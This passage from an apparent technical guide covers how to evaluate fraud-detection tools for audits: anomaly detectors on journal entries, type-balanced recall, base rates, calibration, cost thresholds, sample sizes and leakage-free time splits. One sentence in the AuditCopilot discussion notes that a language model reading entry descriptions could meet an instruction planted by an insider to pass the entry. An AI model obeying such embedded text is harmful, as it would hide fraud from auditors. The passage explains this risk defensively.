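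In the results with 98 hits, at least 95.8 of the hits, on average over five runs, were postings to unseen accounts. An auditor who worked through the list would have tested that one risk about 96 times and the other four hardly at all. She could have found the same postings in seconds with a filter for accounts used only once.

Nearest neighbours had the opposite strengths. In the smallest ledger it found every extreme amount and payment period and 58% of the unusual pairs, but only 10% of the unseen accounts. No detector found more than 15% of the unseen contra accounts in the smallest ledger or more than 5% in the other three, although in two of those three a list of 100 entries had ample room for all the unseen contra accounts. The encoding is probably the reason. The eight detectors without embeddings had a column for every account but only for the 20 most common contra accounts, and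 the autoencoder with embeddings found at most 20% of the unseen accounts.

Gronewald and colleagues also tested harder versions of the task, in which the planted amounts and payment periods were less extreme and the unusual pairs less conspicuous. In the 17,505-posting ledger with 3% of postings altered, the 100 postings that nearest neighbours ranked highest included 83 anomalies at the easy level and 47 at the hard level. A fraudster trying to avoid attention would presumably be harder still to find. But any real errors already in the ledgers counted as false alarms when flagged, so the detectors' true precision could be somewhat higher than reported.

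### Giving each type a fair share of the review

Precision at 100 counts every hit equally, so it doesn't show when most of the hits are of one type. Gronewald and colleagues propose several measures that do. One is type coverage, the number of types with at least one hit on the list. It is easy to understand, but it treats one hit and 90 hits of a type the same.

Fair-share type recall divides the review budget equally among the types and ignores hits beyond each type's share. If a type has fewer anomalies than its share, the rest of its share goes to the other types. In symbols,

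cap for a type = min(number of anomalies of that type, s)

fair-share type recall = average over types of min(hits, cap) / cap

where s is the level at which the caps add up to the review budget, or to the total number of anomalies if that is smaller.

Suppose an auditor can review 100 entries and there are three types, with 10, 200 and 400 anomalies. An equal share would be 33, but the first type has only 10, so the other two split the remaining 90. The caps are 10, 45 and 45. One detector's list has 95 hits, all of the largest type. It scores

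(0/10 + 0/45 + 45/45) / 3 = 0.33

Another has 10, 20 and 20 hits, for a total of 50. It scores

(10/10 + 20/45 + 20/45) / 3 = 0.63

The second list has barely half as many hits, but it gives the auditor a look at all three risks.

On the largest real ledger, each of the five types has a cap of 20. The three detectors with 98 hits score at most 0.23, while nearest neighbours, with 34 hits, scores at least 0.28. On the two smallest ledgers, nearest neighbours has the most hits, but the variational autoencoder and the plain autoencoder score higher because they also find the unseen accounts. These scores use hits averaged over five runs, so a single run on the largest ledger could give a different result.

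A simple average of recall across the types would not have exposed the problem on the largest ledger, because the three detectors would still have ranked highest. Recall divides hits by the number of anomalies in each type, so finding one of the 336 unseen accounts counts five times as much as finding one of the 1,680 extreme amounts.

The equal shares are a convention, and an auditor who cares more about some risks can give those risks more weight. When the researchers tried 300 random sets of weights, nearest neighbours' win over the three on the largest ledger was certain in 63% of them. An audit firm should therefore set its weights from its own risk assessment before comparing products, or it may choose weights that favour the product it already likes.

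### How far down the list each type appears

The first-hit rank is the number of entries an auditor must review before reaching the first anomaly of a given type. Gronewald and colleagues calculated it on a public synthetic ledger with 102,429 entries, 850 of them anomalies of eight types. The ledger describes another garden-tool company and comes from the first author's research group, so it isn't an independent check, but anyone can repeat the test. The last column shows results for a model trained on the correct labels, which an auditor wouldn't have.

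| Planted anomaly | Nearest neighbours | HBOS | ECOD | PCA | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High amount | 43 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| High cash payment | 185 | 429 | 602 | 890 | 35 |
| Entered 10 to 29 days late | 824 | 1,386 | 1,063 | 1,070 | 587 |
| Entered very late | 15 | 661 | 721 | 643 | 55 |
| Outside working hours | 70 | 456 | 395 | 737 | 15 |
| Weekend | 1,001 | 479 | 455 | 4,592 | 124 |
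| Rarely used second bank account | 53 | 30 | 30 | 7 | 24 |
| Settlement linked to an unrelated transaction | 4,641 | 703 | 1,103 | 5,529 | 4,900 |

Nearest neighbours has the most hits in the first 1,000 entries (215), but they cover only six of the eight types. HBOS has 67 hits, covering seven types. ECOD covers all eight types within its first 1,103 entries, and nearest neighbours within its first 4,641. At ten minutes an entry, reviewing that many would take about 184 hours with ECOD and 774 with nearest neighbours. Few audit teams would have time for either, so in practice they would miss some types whichever detector they used.

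HBOS and ECOD are slow to reach most types because legitimate entries fill the top of their lists. Of the first 100 entries from each of HBOS, ECOD, PCA and the two autoencoders without embeddings, 96 to 99 were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities. A company may pay its rent only 12 times a year, so rent is rare in a ledger with thousands of sales. An auditor could reduce this problem by removing accounts she has already tested, or by ranking the entries on each account separately.

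The detectors miss the anomalies in the last row of the table for a different reason. When a customer pays, the accountant links the payment to the invoice it settles. In these anomalies, the link points to an unrelated transaction. The payment looks normal by itself, and the detectors score one line at a time, so they never compare it with the invoice. Even the model trained on labels ranked none of the 20 among its first 1,000 entries.

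The researchers then tried a simple check that counts how many of three fields (user, description and amount) differ between each settlement and the transaction it points to. It ranked all 20 in its first 1,000 entries. It succeeded partly because the same person normally records an invoice and its payment in the simulator. Real companies often separate those jobs as a safeguard, so a change of user would be a poor warning sign, and a difference in amount is more plausible. Until detectors have features that link related entries, an audit team should keep its rule-based matching of invoices and payments.

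### Learning from the auditor's reviews

A tool could also learn from each flag the auditor accepts or rejects. Gronewald and colleagues tested this with a simulated auditor that reviewed 25 entries in each of four rounds and was always right. After each round, the program retrained a neural network to move confirmed anomalies away from normal entries, then reranked the remaining entries.

On the public ledger, the number of anomalies found in 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, but the average number of anomaly types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. In one run, 60 of the 71 anomalies found involved the second bank account. The auditor did not see a high cash payment, an entry made 10 to 29 days late, a weekend posting or a wrongly linked settlement in any of the three runs.

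To check whether the labels caused the improvement, the researchers repeated the retraining without them. This version found an average of 40 anomalies of 3.3 types, so the labels helped the program find more anomalies but not more types. This is probably because the auditor can label only the entries the program shows her. If the first 25 entries include second-bank-account postings but no weekend postings, the program learns to look for more second-bank-account postings and gets no examples of weekend postings.

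Three runs on one synthetic ledger can't establish how often this happens. Feedback also raised the number of hits on all four client ledgers, but the researchers didn't record which types those were. It still seems sensible to reserve part of each round for entries unlike any the auditor has reviewed. A firm that measures only hits could see them rise every year without noticing that whole types of fraud never reach a reviewer.

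The starting list also varied, containing 19, 37 or 64 anomalies depending on the random numbers used to initialise the network. Two audit teams using the same software on the same ledger could therefore get quite different lists.

### Combining filters and detectors

Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the filters' list of 10,592 entries. One kept only the entries that a detector also flagged, and the other gave the detector the filter results as extra inputs. An isolation forest gave the best results.

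| Method | Anomalies found, out of 573 | Normal entries flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four filters | 573 | 10,019 | 5% |
| Isolation forest | 554 | 5,546 | 9% |
| Entries flagged by both | 554 | 1,214 | 31% |
| Isolation forest with filter results as inputs | 573 | 1,881 | 23% |

The paper reports a precision of 0.66 for the third method, which is the average of 31% for anomalies and almost 100% for normal entries. An auditor who reads 0.66 as the share of flagged entries that are anomalies would expect about twice as many anomalies as she would find.

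Keeping only the entries that both methods flag saves the most work, but it discards everything the filters miss. No planted anomalies were lost this way in this test, because the filters had flagged all of them, but an entry designed to avoid the filters would be missed. Using the filter results as inputs lets the detector flag entries outside the filters' lists, although this test can't show whether it would flag the right ones.

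An autoencoder found 138 of the 573 anomalies, or 194 with the filter results. It couldn't have found them all, because the researchers had set it to flag the top 1% of entries, which is 511. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of threshold as well as the method.

A third way to combine filters and detectors is to run the filters first and have a detector rank the entries each filter returns. On the public ledger, the filter for weekend and out-of-hours postings returns 16,493 entries, of which 2.5% are anomalies. Gronewald and colleagues report that 23 of the 100 entries the best detector ranked highest were anomalies. For the filter on large amounts, anomalies made up 10% of the full list and 63% of the top 100. This ranking would help a team that would otherwise choose 100 entries by hunch. But the other 16,393 weekend and out-of-hours entries also met the auditor's criteria,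 and the PCAOB staff expect an appropriate reason for leaving them out. A low score would be a weak reason if it came from a detector that misses most weekend anomalies.

*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual detector with language models. On 5,000 synthetic entries with 50 anomalies, an isolation forest found all 50 with 169 false alarms. Mistral 8B, a small open model, found 48 with 12 false alarms, while GPT-5-mini found all 50 with 466. The models also write an explanation for each flag, which an auditor may find useful but shouldn't treat as a reliable account of how the model decided.

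Their evaluation on a real ledger is much weaker evidence, because it had no independent labels. The researchers marked entries as anomalies if standard rule-based tests selected them, so the evaluation measured how well the models reproduced those rules. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. One model raised 32 false alarms when the prompt included an isolation forest's result and 1,973 when it didn't. Language models also bring a new risk because they read the text description of each entry, where somebody inside the company could write an instruction to pass it.

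### A comparison with two auditors

In *Autoencoder Neural Networks versus External Auditors* (2020), Schultz and Tropmann-Frick asked two auditors, each with more than ten years' experience, to independently mark the unusual entries in three accounts from a food company's ledger. One of the two was the company's external auditor. The study used no planted anomalies.

On the largest account, domestic revenue, the first auditor marked 200 of the 6,643 entries as unusual and the second marked 32, with only 25 in common. The reported agreement of 97.3% is high mostly because both auditors left nearly all the entries unmarked. When the two met to discuss their differences, they accepted every entry that either had marked, for a final list of 207. By that standard, the second auditor had found 15% of the unusual entries. Both said it was hard to stay focused on so many entries, though the work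 on all three accounts took only about two hours.

On the domestic revenue account, the autoencoder flagged 702 entries, including 191 of the 207 the auditors had marked as unusual, so its recall was 92% and its precision 27%. It found every marked entry on the two smaller accounts, again with a precision of about 27%. After seeing its flags, the auditors decided that 35 more entries on the domestic revenue account were unusual, which raised its precision there to 32%. The network may have found entries they had overlooked, or they may have been more willing to call an entry unusual once a computer had flagged it, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

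The 16 entries the network missed included entries for customers who appeared only once, entries by users with few postings, and entries close to the year-end. Filters for two of these traits are standard in journal entry testing, which is another reason to run filters alongside a detector.

The result is encouraging for programs meant to pick out entries auditors would want to examine, but it doesn't measure fraud detection, because the auditors' list includes anything worth investigating, whether or not it was wrong. The low agreement between the auditors also matters for tools that learn from feedback. The simulated auditor was always right, but a tool trained by the second auditor alone would have learned that 175 of the 207 entries were normal.

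Labels of this kind may favour particular methods. *Evaluation of Outlier Detection Methods for Anomaly Detection in Journal Entries* (Schreier, Gnoss and colleagues, 2024) reports that HBOS was among the best methods on three accounts that external auditors had labelled, but did little better than chance on the four DATEV ledgers. This may be because auditors judge entries partly by how rare each value is. The two auditors in the 2020 study worked with a sheet that listed how often every value occurred, which is close to what HBOS calculates.

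### False entries that look ordinary

None of the planted types closely resembles the pump maker's sale to its friendly distributor. A manager who wants to inflate revenue has to post to the sales account, so she has little reason to invent an account code. A familiar customer with a plausible invoice will also attract less attention than a new customer.

If the sales director records the $3 million shipment as one invoice, a detector may well flag the amount. If he splits it into 60 invoices of $50,000, each could have an ordinary amount, account, customer and user. An autoencoder would rebuild them accurately, and a nearest-neighbour detector would find plenty of similar postings, including the other 59. A detector might flag the total, but only if its developer had included a feature that adds up sales by customer and week.

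## Choosing performance measures and the number of test cases

When a developer adds a feature to a fraud detector, her choice of performance measure can affect whether the detector appears to have improved. The result can also depend on whether her test contains enough known frauds to distinguish a real improvement from chance.

### The effect of a low base rate

Suppose two audit firms each have a tool that has a recall of 70% and wrongly flags 10% of good cases. One firm runs its tool on 6,000 companies, 42 of which are misreporting. That base rate, 0.7%, is the one Walker calculates for the data Bao and colleagues used. The other firm runs its tool on 100,000 journal entries, 50 of which are bad.

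| | 6,000 companies | 100,000 journal entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 42 | 50 |
| Bad cases flagged | 29 | 35 |
| Good cases flagged | 596 | 9,995 |
| Precision | 4.7% | 0.35% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy if the tool flagged nothing | 99.3% | 99.95% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Precision falls because there are so many good cases to flag by mistake. In odds, the calculation takes one step:

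odds after a flag = odds before × recall / false-alarm rate

A flag from either tool multiplies the odds of fraud by 7, the 70% recall divided by the 10% false-alarm rate. The odds rise from 1 to 142 to about 1 to 20 for a company, and from 1 to 1,999 to about 1 to 286 for a journal entry. To reach even 10% precision on the ledger with the same recall, the tool could flag only 315 good entries, a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

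A fraud-detection tool can have lower accuracy than a program that flags nothing. *Empirical study of Machine Learning Classifier Evaluation Metrics behavior* (2022) tested common measures on data resembling credit card fraud, with the share of fraud varying from 0.01% to 50% and some labels wrong. Accuracy was unsuitable even when the imbalance between fraudulent and legitimate cases was mild, and no other measure was best in every case.

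### AUC and precision-recall curves

The AUC is 0.80 in both columns, although one tool's flags are 13 times as precise as the other's. AUC depends only on recall and the false-alarm rate at each threshold, and the curve plotted from these two rates doesn't change with the share of bad cases (*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, 2024). When good cases are very numerous, thousands of false alarms can still be a small percentage of them (*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, 2026).

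A precision-recall curve plots the precision an auditor would get at each level of recall. At 70% recall, it would show precision of 4.7% for the companies and 0.35% for the journal entries, so the difference is easy to see. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommended these curves for data in which positive cases are rare, and many researchers now summarise them by the area under the curve. A random ranking has an area roughly equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.10 is good when 0.7% of cases are fraudulent but very poor when half are.

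McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision-recall curve isn't generally better than AUC for rare cases. The two measures weight improvements differently. If a ledger has a single bad entry and a new version of the detector moves it from second place to first, the area under the precision-recall curve (in its usual step-by-step form) rises from 0.5 to 1. If the new version moves the entry from 1,000th place to 999th, the area rises by about a millionth. AUC rises by the same tiny amount in both cases.

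McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUC when misses are serious or nobody yet knows how people will use the model, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are the main concern. They warn that choosing models by precision-recall area can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. In one of their simulations, repeatedly choosing the version with the larger area worsened the ranking for the group with a 1% base rate and improved it for the group with a 5% base rate. An audit firm that chose models this way could get better at ranking its clients in an often-prosecuted industry and worse at ranking the rest.

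### Measures for a fixed review budget

An audit team usually knows roughly how many cases it can review, so it doesn't need a measure that summarizes performance across every threshold. Suppose the firm can look closely at the 60 highest-ranked of the 6,000 companies, the top 1%, and these include 6 of the 42 misreporting companies. Precision at that budget is 6 / 60 = 10% and recall is 6 / 42 = 14%. A developer should also report the highest possible figures, since even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 42 / 60 = 70%.

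Bao and colleagues used a measure called NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit for frauds near the top of the list. They calculated it for the top 1% of companies because the SEC typically pursues less than 1% in a year, as they explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection*. The calculation is

DCG = sum over hits of 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

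NDCG = DCG / DCG of a perfect ranking

Suppose a model's top 60 companies include three frauds, at ranks 1, 3 and 7. Its DCG is 1 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 1.83. A perfect ranking would put all 42 frauds first, for a DCG of 11.46, so the model's NDCG is 0.16. If the same three frauds were at ranks 15, 31 and 60, the NDCG would be 0.05. An auditor who might stop halfway down the list would much prefer the first ranking, but one who will review all 60 companies should ignore the difference in NDCG, because both lists contain the same three frauds.

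The best-known result in this field depends on the choice of measure. Bao and colleagues originally reported that RUSBoost beat logistic regression by 7.9% on AUC and 75% on NDCG, but they later corrected an error in their data. According to Gow, the corrected figures for 2003 to 2008 put RUSBoost 7.7% ahead on AUC and 13.2% behind on NDCG, with 10 hits in the top 1% against 8 for logistic regression. Reporting only AUC would have hidden most of the correction's effect.

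### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match the actual rates, so that one in ten of the cases scoring 10% is bad. To check this, a tester groups cases with similar scores and counts the bad ones in each group. Among 100 companies scoring about 10%, she should expect 10 bad ones, but anything from 5 to 16 would be consistent with good calibration. Low scores are harder to check. If 100 companies score 1% and none is bad, the true rate could easily be 0% or 2%.

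If a method discards honest companies during training, the model's scores must be corrected to give the probability of fraud in the full population. Suppose a model trained on the 42 frauds and 42 of the honest companies gives a company a score of 90%, and this is the correct probability for that balanced sample. The odds of fraud in the sample are then 9 to 1. In the full population, honest companies are about 142 times as common as frauds, so the odds fall to 9 to 142, a probability of about 6%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the companies.

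Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that scored every company at 0.7% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't distinguish higher-risk companies from lower-risk ones. A model calibrated to AAERs also gives only the chance of an AAER, not the chance of fraud.

### Setting a threshold when a miss costs more

With calibrated scores, an auditor can work out the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Flagging a case is worthwhile if its probability of being bad, times the cost of a miss, exceeds its probability of being good, times the cost of a false alarm. This gives

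threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the auditor should flag every item with at least a 1% chance of being bad.

If the scores are not calibrated, she can add up the costs at each threshold on a test set. The next table shows the totals for the hypothetical ledger of 1,000 entries, 10 of them bad, with each false alarm counted as one unit of cost.

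| Flag entries scoring at least | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 | 66 | 306 | 1,206 | 6,006 |
| 0.7 | 43 | 3 | 73 | 193 | 643 | 3,043 |
| 0.4 | 191 | 1 | 201 | 241 | 391 | 1,191 |
| 0 (everything) | 990 | 0 | 990 | 990 | 990 | 990 |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the auditor doesn't need an exact figure. A threshold of 0.7 is best when a miss is between about 12 and 74 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.4 is best from there up to 799 times. She should also give a large missed entry more weight than a small one.

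A review budget implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, even if nobody has chosen one. If the team stops after reviewing an entry with a 2% chance of being bad, it is acting as if a miss costs no more than about 49 times as much as a false alarm. A partner who thinks a miss costs more than that has a reason to add review hours.

Auditors already treat false alarms and misses differently. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, explains that if a sample wrongly suggests a balance is misstated, further work will ordinarily correct the mistake, so the audit is only less efficient. If the sample wrongly clears the balance, the audit is less effective. Taylor, in *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance*, argues that accounting researchers typically give far more weight to false alarms than to misses, and that this makes their results less useful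 to others.

False alarms can make a fraud model too expensive to use. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst (2021) compared seven company-level models by estimating the benefit of catching a fraud and the cost of a false alarm for auditors, investors and regulators. Even the best models produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they caught, and all seven were too costly for auditors, even among companies where misreporting was more likely. For investors, only the M-score and, at higher thresholds, the F-score gave a net benefit. Several models were worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations anyway. Beneish and Vorst found similar results when they used restatements as labels.

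Beneish invented the M-score, so it would be good for other researchers to repeat the comparison. The conclusion about auditors depends on how they respond to a flagged company, since asking a few extra questions costs far less than turning away a client.

### Which measure suits which use

| Use of the output | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Prompt for questions | Precision |
| Risk assessment that adds work | Precision and recall for the number of companies or accounts that will get extra work |
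| Risk assessment that reduces work | Calibration of the low scores, and the share of bad cases among them |
| Selecting items to test | Recall within the review budget, separately for each type of misstatement |
| Replacing a test | The upper limit on the miss rate at a fixed threshold, with the number of false alarms at that threshold |

For item selection, fair-share type recall combines the separate figures into one. Expected cost is useful for every row of the table if the audit firm can estimate what the mistakes cost. AUC isn't in the table because it doesn't measure how well a tool does any of these jobs, though a developer can use it to compare early versions of a model.

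### How many known cases a claim needs

Suppose a tool catches all 20 known frauds in a test. Its measured miss rate is zero, but a tool that misses 14% of frauds would also catch 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. In general, a tool with a true miss rate of m catches n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit, the highest miss rate that the test hasn't ruled out:

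upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 14% for a score of 20 out of 20. A perfect score on 29 cases lowers it to 10%, the level the auditor in the detection-risk example needed. A perfect score on 59 cases lowers it to 5%, and one on 299 cases lowers it to 1%.

Auditors make the same calculation when they test controls. In attribute sampling, they check a sample of items for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a manager approved each invoice, and decide beforehand what rate of deviations they can tolerate. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who can tolerate 5% and finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high. To test a tool, she can use known frauds as the items and count each one the tool misses as a deviation.

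The AICPA publishes audit sample sizes, which *Benchmark against Appendix A (AICPA 2017)* (Derks, 2024) reproduces to check audit software. When applied to testing a machine-learning tool, these sample sizes give the number of cases with known outcomes needed for 95% confidence.

| Cases the tool misses | To support a miss rate below 20% | Below 10% | Below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
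| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |
| 3 | 37 | 76 | 153 |
| 4 | 44 | 89 | 181 |

A tool that misses 2 of 60 frauds has a measured miss rate of 3.3%, but the upper limit for its true miss rate is 10.2%, according to McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which is taken from the AICPA's guide.

GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, accepts 90% confidence for tests of controls because auditors generally get further assurance from other tests. At that level, 45 items without a deviation are enough to support a 5% limit on the deviation rate. An audit firm could apply the same reasoning to a tool that works alongside other procedures, and 22 correct results out of 22 would then support a 10% limit on the error rate. That confidence level would be hard to justify for a tool that replaces those procedures.

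GAO also warns auditors against enlarging a sample after a disappointing result unless they planned to do so. Suppose a developer tests a tool on 29 frauds and it misses one. She could then add 17 more, because a test of 46 frauds allows one miss. If the tool's true miss rate is 10%, its chance of passing at either stage is about 7%, compared with 5% for a single test of either size. That chance keeps growing if she adds cases after every failure.

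### Representative and independent cases

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. For audit samples, the PCAOB requires that every item in the population has a chance of selection. A test set of frauds can't meet that requirement because it leaves out undiscovered ones, so a tool that catches 29 out of 29 known frauds may still miss far more than 10% of those not yet discovered.

Test cases that resemble one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Bao and colleagues' 964 fraudulent company-years come from only 413 enforcement cases, by Walker's count, because many frauds lasted several years. The problem can be worse with planted errors. If a script creates 336 entries by making the same change each time, a tool that catches one will probably catch nearly all of them.

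Adding honest companies to a test doesn't make the estimate of recall more precise. In the example of 6,000 companies, the false-alarm rate of 10% has a narrow 95% confidence interval, about 9% to 11%, because it is estimated from 5,958 honest companies. The recall of 70% is estimated from only 42 frauds, so its interval is wider, about 54% to 81%. A developer who advertises a test on 100,000 records should say how many of them were fraudulent.

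Few datasets have enough frauds to support a claim about each type of fraud. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's miss rate is below 10% for each of five types, a tester needs at least 29 cases of each, or 145 in all, and the tool has to catch every one. For 95% confidence that all five claims are true together, each claim needs 99% confidence, which takes 44 cases per type, or 220 in all. The Japanese benchmark had 122 fraudulent reports in its test set, or about 24 per type if five types were equally common. *Predicting financial statement manipulation in South Africa* (2023) tested the M-score and F-score on 23 manipulators. A model that caught all 23 could still have a true miss rate of 12%, and the uncertainty would be greater for each type.

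SEC enforcement produces about 27 cases a year across the US market. Most models miss many of them, so the number of test cases needed in practice is much larger. For company-level fraud, I don't see how a developer could use public data to support a claim of a low miss rate for each type. For journal entries, testers can plant enough errors, but the test then covers only the errors they thought to plant.

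### Comparing the tool with what it would replace

A tool's performance should be compared with that of whatever method the audit team would otherwise use. A recall of 70% is an improvement if the current method finds 40% of cases, but not if it finds 80%. For journal entries, the current method is usually a set of filters plus entries the auditor picks. For whole companies, it might be a logistic regression such as the F-score, or a partner's judgement. The comparison should use the same cases and the same review budget for both methods, because a tool that flags 500 entries should find more than an auditor who picks 100.

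Suppose a test ledger contains 60 bad entries and each method may select 100 entries for review. The tool catches 42 of the bad ones (70%) and the filters catch 36 (60%).

| | Filters catch it | Filters miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool catches it | 30 | 12 |
| Tool misses it | 6 | 12 |

The 42 entries on which the methods agree can't show which is better, so the comparison rests on the other 18, which split 12 to 6. The difference in recall is (12 − 6) / 60 = 10 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

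difference ± 1.96 × √(12 + 6 − (12 − 6)² / 60) / 60

which gives 10 ± 13.6, or from about −4 to 24 points. The tool could be slightly worse than the filters or a great deal better. With four times as many bad entries in the same proportions, the interval would be about 3 to 17 points, and the firm could be fairly confident that the tool was an improvement.

The same reasoning applies to the corrected comparison of RUSBoost with logistic regression, 10 hits against 8. Gow adds that Walker found 8 hits for each. Suppose the count of 10 is right, and RUSBoost found all 8 of the frauds that logistic regression found, plus two more. If two equally good models disagreed on two frauds, one of them would find both half the time. If the lists overlapped less, the evidence would be weaker. Six years of US enforcement data were therefore not enough to show whether either model was better at the top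 of the list, where an auditor would use them.

A firm that wants to replace an existing test with a tool only has to show that the tool isn't much worse. It should decide in advance how much recall it is willing to lose. With a limit of 5 points, the tool in the example would just pass, because the lower end of the interval is about −4. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a comparison with only six bad entries would almost never detect one.

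Auditors' own selections are the hardest baseline to measure, because two experienced auditors can choose very different entries from the same ledger. A tester should have several auditors each pick 100 entries from a ledger with planted errors, without seeing the tool's list, and report both the average number of planted errors found and the spread. The spread matters because a tool that finds more errors than the average auditor may still find fewer than the best one on the team.

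## Testing on later years and on companies the model has not seen

Suppose a developer has 30,000 company-years of accounts, trains a model on a random 80% of them and tests it on the other 20%. This random split is the standard out-of-sample test in machine learning. It works when each case is independent of the rest, but a company's accounts are not independent from year to year. For example, a pump maker's figures for 2015 look much like its figures for 2014 and 2016, and if its managers invented sales in all three years, all three rows are labelled "fraud". When one of these rows is in the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The model can then classify the test row correctly by matching it to the company's other years, which does not help an auditor whose client has not yet been accused of fraud.

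Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, call this cross-sectional leakage. A random split also causes temporal leakage, in which a model that is supposed to predict earlier years is trained on information from later ones. Suppose the SEC cracks down on software companies in 2006. A model trained on a random 80% of that year's cases will give software companies high scores in the other 20%, but a model built in 2005 would have had no data on the crackdown.

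| How the developer splits the data | Same companies in training and test | Same years in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Company-years at random | Yes | Yes |
| Companies at random | No | Yes |
| Whole industries or countries | No | Yes |
| By date | Yes | No |
| By date and company together | No | No |

Cerqua and colleagues recommend splitting the data by unit, such as a company, when the aim is to fill in missing outcomes for the same years, and by date when the aim is to forecast. They consider a random split of unit-years wrong for both. Splitting by both date and company prevents leaks from later years and from the same company, but it leaves less data and may make predictions worse. They tested predictions of incomes in US counties, so their results don't show how large the effect is for fraud.

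Auditors need forecasts, so a fraud model has to pass a test on data from years after those it was trained on. They also accept new clients, so the model should pass a test on companies that weren't in its training data.

### A sound test, step by step

The test should imitate an auditor who has to use the model on a particular date, with only the information available then.

1. Choose a test year and a prediction date. For accounts from fiscal 2003, the date might be 30 September 2004, when nearly every company has published.
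2. Train the model on earlier years, counting as fraud only the cases that were public by the prediction date.
3. Leave a gap between the last training year and the test year, because few of the most recent frauds have come to light.
4. Use a separate validation period to choose settings, such as the number of trees.
5. Freeze the model, its inputs and its threshold.
6. Score the test year once. Then move everything forward a year and repeat.
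7. Report the results separately for companies, industries and countries that were absent from training.

In his dissertation, Walker calls the repeated version "walk-forward" testing, a name he takes from the rating agency Moody's. Repeating the test shows how much performance varies from year to year, which an average would hide.

Developers often get the second and third steps wrong. Somebody working in 2026 can train a model for a test on 2002 using every AAER issued for fiscal 2000, including those an analyst in 2002 could not have seen. *Prediction*, a textbook chapter that Gow was preparing when he wrote his note on Bao and colleagues, reports that the median AAER came out 3.7 years after the end of the last fiscal year it covered. The table shows what share of the frauds that eventually led to an AAER still had none on 30 September 2002.

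| Fiscal year of the fraud | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with no AAER yet | 18% | 24% | 51% | 70% | 83% | 90% |

Training a model on labels that were not yet available at the time makes its test results look too good. Using only the labels available then, with no gap between the training and test years, makes the test fair, but nine out of ten of the frauds now known in the most recent training years are labelled honest. A longer gap makes the labels more accurate but the training data older. Walker chose a gap of four years, the median delay in a sample of releases he collected by hand, although news of a fraud often breaks sooner.

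The validation period needs its own gap. The middle column below shows how Bao and colleagues prepared their model for its first test year, and the last column shows the same design with a four-year gap.

| Stage | Two-year gap | Four-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Train the candidate versions | 1991–1999 | 1991–1995 |
| Choose the best one | 2001 | 1999 |
| Retrain it on all usable years | 1991–2001 | 1991–1999 |
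| Test it | 2003 | 2003 |

With the longer gap, the developer has only five years of data for training the candidates, and in either case she chooses between them on a single year. *Prediction* instead uses cross-validation, which divides the companies into five groups, trains on four and checks the settings on the fifth, then repeats this with each group in turn. All the years of one company stay in the same group, because otherwise the model could learn to recognize a company rather than signs of fraud. The chapter gives the example of an input for whether the finance chief's initials are AF, as Andrew Fastow's were at Enron. If Enron's 1998 and 1999 accounts were in the training data and its 2000 accounts were in the validation data, the initials would look like an excellent sign of fraud, even though they would be useless for any other company.

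Cross-validation of this kind can use later years to predict earlier ones because it is only used to choose settings, but the final test must not use data from years after the ones it predicts.

Holding out companies is simple, but holding out whole industries or countries soon leaves too few known frauds to work with. If the 413 cases in Bao and colleagues' data were spread evenly over ten industries, each would have about 41 over 24 years, and far fewer in any test period. An audit network that wants to use a US-trained model in Brazil still has to test it on Brazilian cases, even if the result has a wide margin of error. For a model trained on labelled ledger entries, the equivalent is to hold out whole clients. All the entries from one scheme also have to stay together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the model could train on 59 of the friendly distributor's 60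 invoices, and flagging the last one would be counted as detecting a new fraud.

### The dispute over Bao and colleagues' result

The best-documented failure of an out-of-sample test in this field comes from Bao and colleagues' 2020 article in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, although they knew about the danger and described a remedy. They used 146,045 company-years from 1991 to 2014, of which 964 belong to 413 AAER cases, according to Walker. The main test covered 2003 to 2008. For each year, they trained RUSBoost, the boosting method that discards most honest companies, on data ending two years earlier and flagged the top 1% of companies, about 60 a year.

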